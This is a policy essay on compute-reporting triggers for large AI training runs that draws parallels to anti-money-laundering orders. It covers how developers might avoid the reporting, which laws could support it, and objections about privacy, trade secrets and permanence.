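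Software could help separate training from other work by measuring how steadily the chips run and how they communicate. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a program identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. They warn that real customers vary more than the test jobs did, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. If 300 customers cross the trigger and 15 of them are training large models, a program that is right 95 percent of the time about each customer would flag about 14 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 285, so about half of the flagged customers would be doing something else. Heim and colleagues would therefore also ask customers to declare what they are doing, and follow up when the software's result is uncertain.

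### Where a developer could go instead

Developers could respond to a temporary trigger in much the same ways as launderers respond to an order, but at different costs.

If an order covers only some providers, a developer can rent from one it doesn't cover. Large clusters are scarce, though, and Egan and Heim note that customers usually have to reserve thousands of accelerators in advance and negotiate with a sales team. Switching providers is therefore much harder than going to another check casher nearby, although a developer who has not yet signed a contract has more choice.

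Providers in other countries may be beyond the order's reach. Heim and colleagues warn that a country acting alone could push the riskiest projects to places with less oversight. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, cites reports that China may be remotely renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Working together at about the speed of the accelerators in the example, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over four days. A US order could still cover any of these chips owned by American providers.

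Developers who own their chips don't need to move, because they have no outside provider to report them. A temporary order is unlikely to persuade anyone to build a data center, but several of the largest AI developers already have their own. Egan and Heim wanted to cover these developers too and thought the government would probably need additional legal authority to do so. Heim and colleagues see a particular risk of false reports where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, since both benefit from faster progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

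A developer could also train a smaller model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) among the ways around a compute threshold. A lower trigger makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it, but it does little about methods that need much less compute. The order may still have reduced the risk if the smaller model is less capable, but if it is just as capable, compute was the wrong thing to measure.

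Finally, a developer could wait for the order to expire. Waiting is expensive if the developer has already rented the machines, since 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour cost $4.8 million a day. The developer would also fall behind, because the compute used to train leading models doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and an order lasts roughly that long. But a developer who is not competing for the lead could use the machines for other work and start the large run later.

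### Easier to count than cash, harder to judge

Few companies can supply enough compute to train a leading model. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples, so an order might need to cover only a few firms, as the real-estate orders did, rather than the 2,300 businesses covered in Los Angeles. These providers measure their customers' use to bill them, and Heim and colleagues judge that it would be very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify the billing data. Providers also have a commercial reason to record all of that use, unlike shops that take drug cash and have reason to hide it.

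Companies that can measure their compute accurately may still not report it accurately. Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regulation provides an independent technical way to check the compute that companies report. Commerce does not appear to have finalized its 2024 proposal for reporting by cloud providers, so the paper goes too far in arguing that the 2023 US executive order showed such reporting was feasible.

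Providers usually cannot see what their customers are running, and some sell "confidential computing", in which the chip hides a customer's code and data even from the provider. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove how many operations a run had used without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

The more basic difficulty is deciding what a report means. Money laundering is a crime, so investigators reading a report about cash know what they are looking for, and the report can lead to an arrest. Because training a large model is legal, a report about compute would by itself show only that someone had bought a lot of it.

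A temporary trigger would be most useful where it helped enforce another duty. For example, if developers must notify a regulator about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, officials could compare those notices with the providers' reports. A customer with a combined total of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and no notice would be a lead, though the explanation might be innocent. A customer that export rules bar from renting the chips would be another. Officials could also count these cases to judge whether the order was worth renewing.

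### What legal basis would it need?

The Treasury might be able to use section 5326 for a narrow version of this trigger. The section covers transfers of funds and any trade or business, so its wording might let the Treasury order a named cloud provider to report payments above $10 million. But the reports would show spending instead of computing operations and would miss developers who own their chips. The Treasury would also need to link the order to the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act, which would be difficult if its real concern was the safety of AI models.

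The 2023 executive order relied on two other laws, and Heim and colleagues explain the limits of both. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows controls on transactions with foreign persons once the president declares a national emergency, so it would not cover an American developer renting American machines. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information to assess the country's industrial base, but does not establish continuous reporting or a way to verify the information reported.

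Export-control law has a different gap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that cloud services were outside its powers, according to IAPS. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear authority over remote access, but only by customers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so it would not cover an American developer either.

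A targeted trigger for domestic customers would therefore probably need a new statute. To avoid the dispute over the border order, Congress could state whether an order may bind a whole class of providers and whether the agency must first take comments. It could also set a minimum number of operations, whereas section 5326 has no minimum amount. The definition of a provider matters too. IAPS criticizes the Senate bill for covering companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure but not those that offer a managed platform, on which a customer could train the same model.

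### Objections and replies

The government would collect information about customers who had done nothing wrong. Foreign customers may have particular reason to worry, because officials could use the reports for intelligence or trade policy. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. There is a good answer to these concerns when the trigger is 10²⁵, because a customer who spends $14 million on compute is almost always a company, and the provider would report who it was and how much it used, not its code or data. The answer is weak if officials can keep lowering the trigger, so it depends on the statute setting a minimum. The reports would also contain some personal information, since the details that Egan and Heim suggest collecting include the birth dates and home addresses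 of beneficial owners.

Heim and colleagues suggest a more private arrangement, in which providers keep records and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The South Florida check cashers also kept records instead of filing reports. But Heim and colleagues' arrangement would not work in the four-provider example, where each provider sees a customer below the threshold and has no reason to suspect a violation. The government can discover a split run only if it or someone else sees information about customers who look innocent.

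Developers would object that the reports reveal trade secrets. A competitor could use the size and start date of a training run to estimate when to expect a new model and how large it might be. Sharing information between providers makes this worse, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines and also develop AI models. Heim and Egan propose that companies send sensitive information only to the government, which would keep it confidential. Companies could also report the size of a run as a range, such as 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵, instead of an exact figure. These measures reduce the risk, but a leak from a central database would expose many developers at once.

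A reporting duty could also hurt small providers, which have fewer staff to check customers' identities and may lose business to firms outside the order. The trigger exempts providers with fewer than about 1,600 accelerators of the kind in the example, because they could not supply 10²⁵ operations to anyone in 180 days. A slightly larger provider might have only one or two customers to report, so most of its work would be checking owners and tracking customers who were approaching the trigger. Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the trigger. The government could pay for shared software or do the ownership checks. It would be harder to stop customers from leaving, so an order should cover all the providers that compete for the same large contracts, even though a court would then be more likely to call it a rule.

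The last objection is that a temporary power may become permanent. The real-estate orders lasted nearly ten years, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that critics could see a constant state of national emergency as government overreach. Officials can reply that each renewal requires a new finding, but that requirement did little to limit the real-estate orders. Congress could answer the objection better by setting a fixed limit in the statute, such as one renewal, after which the agency would have to propose an ordinary rule or let the trigger lapse. It could also require the agency to publish, before any renewal, how many reports it had received, how many unreported runs those reports had revealed and what the reporting had cost.
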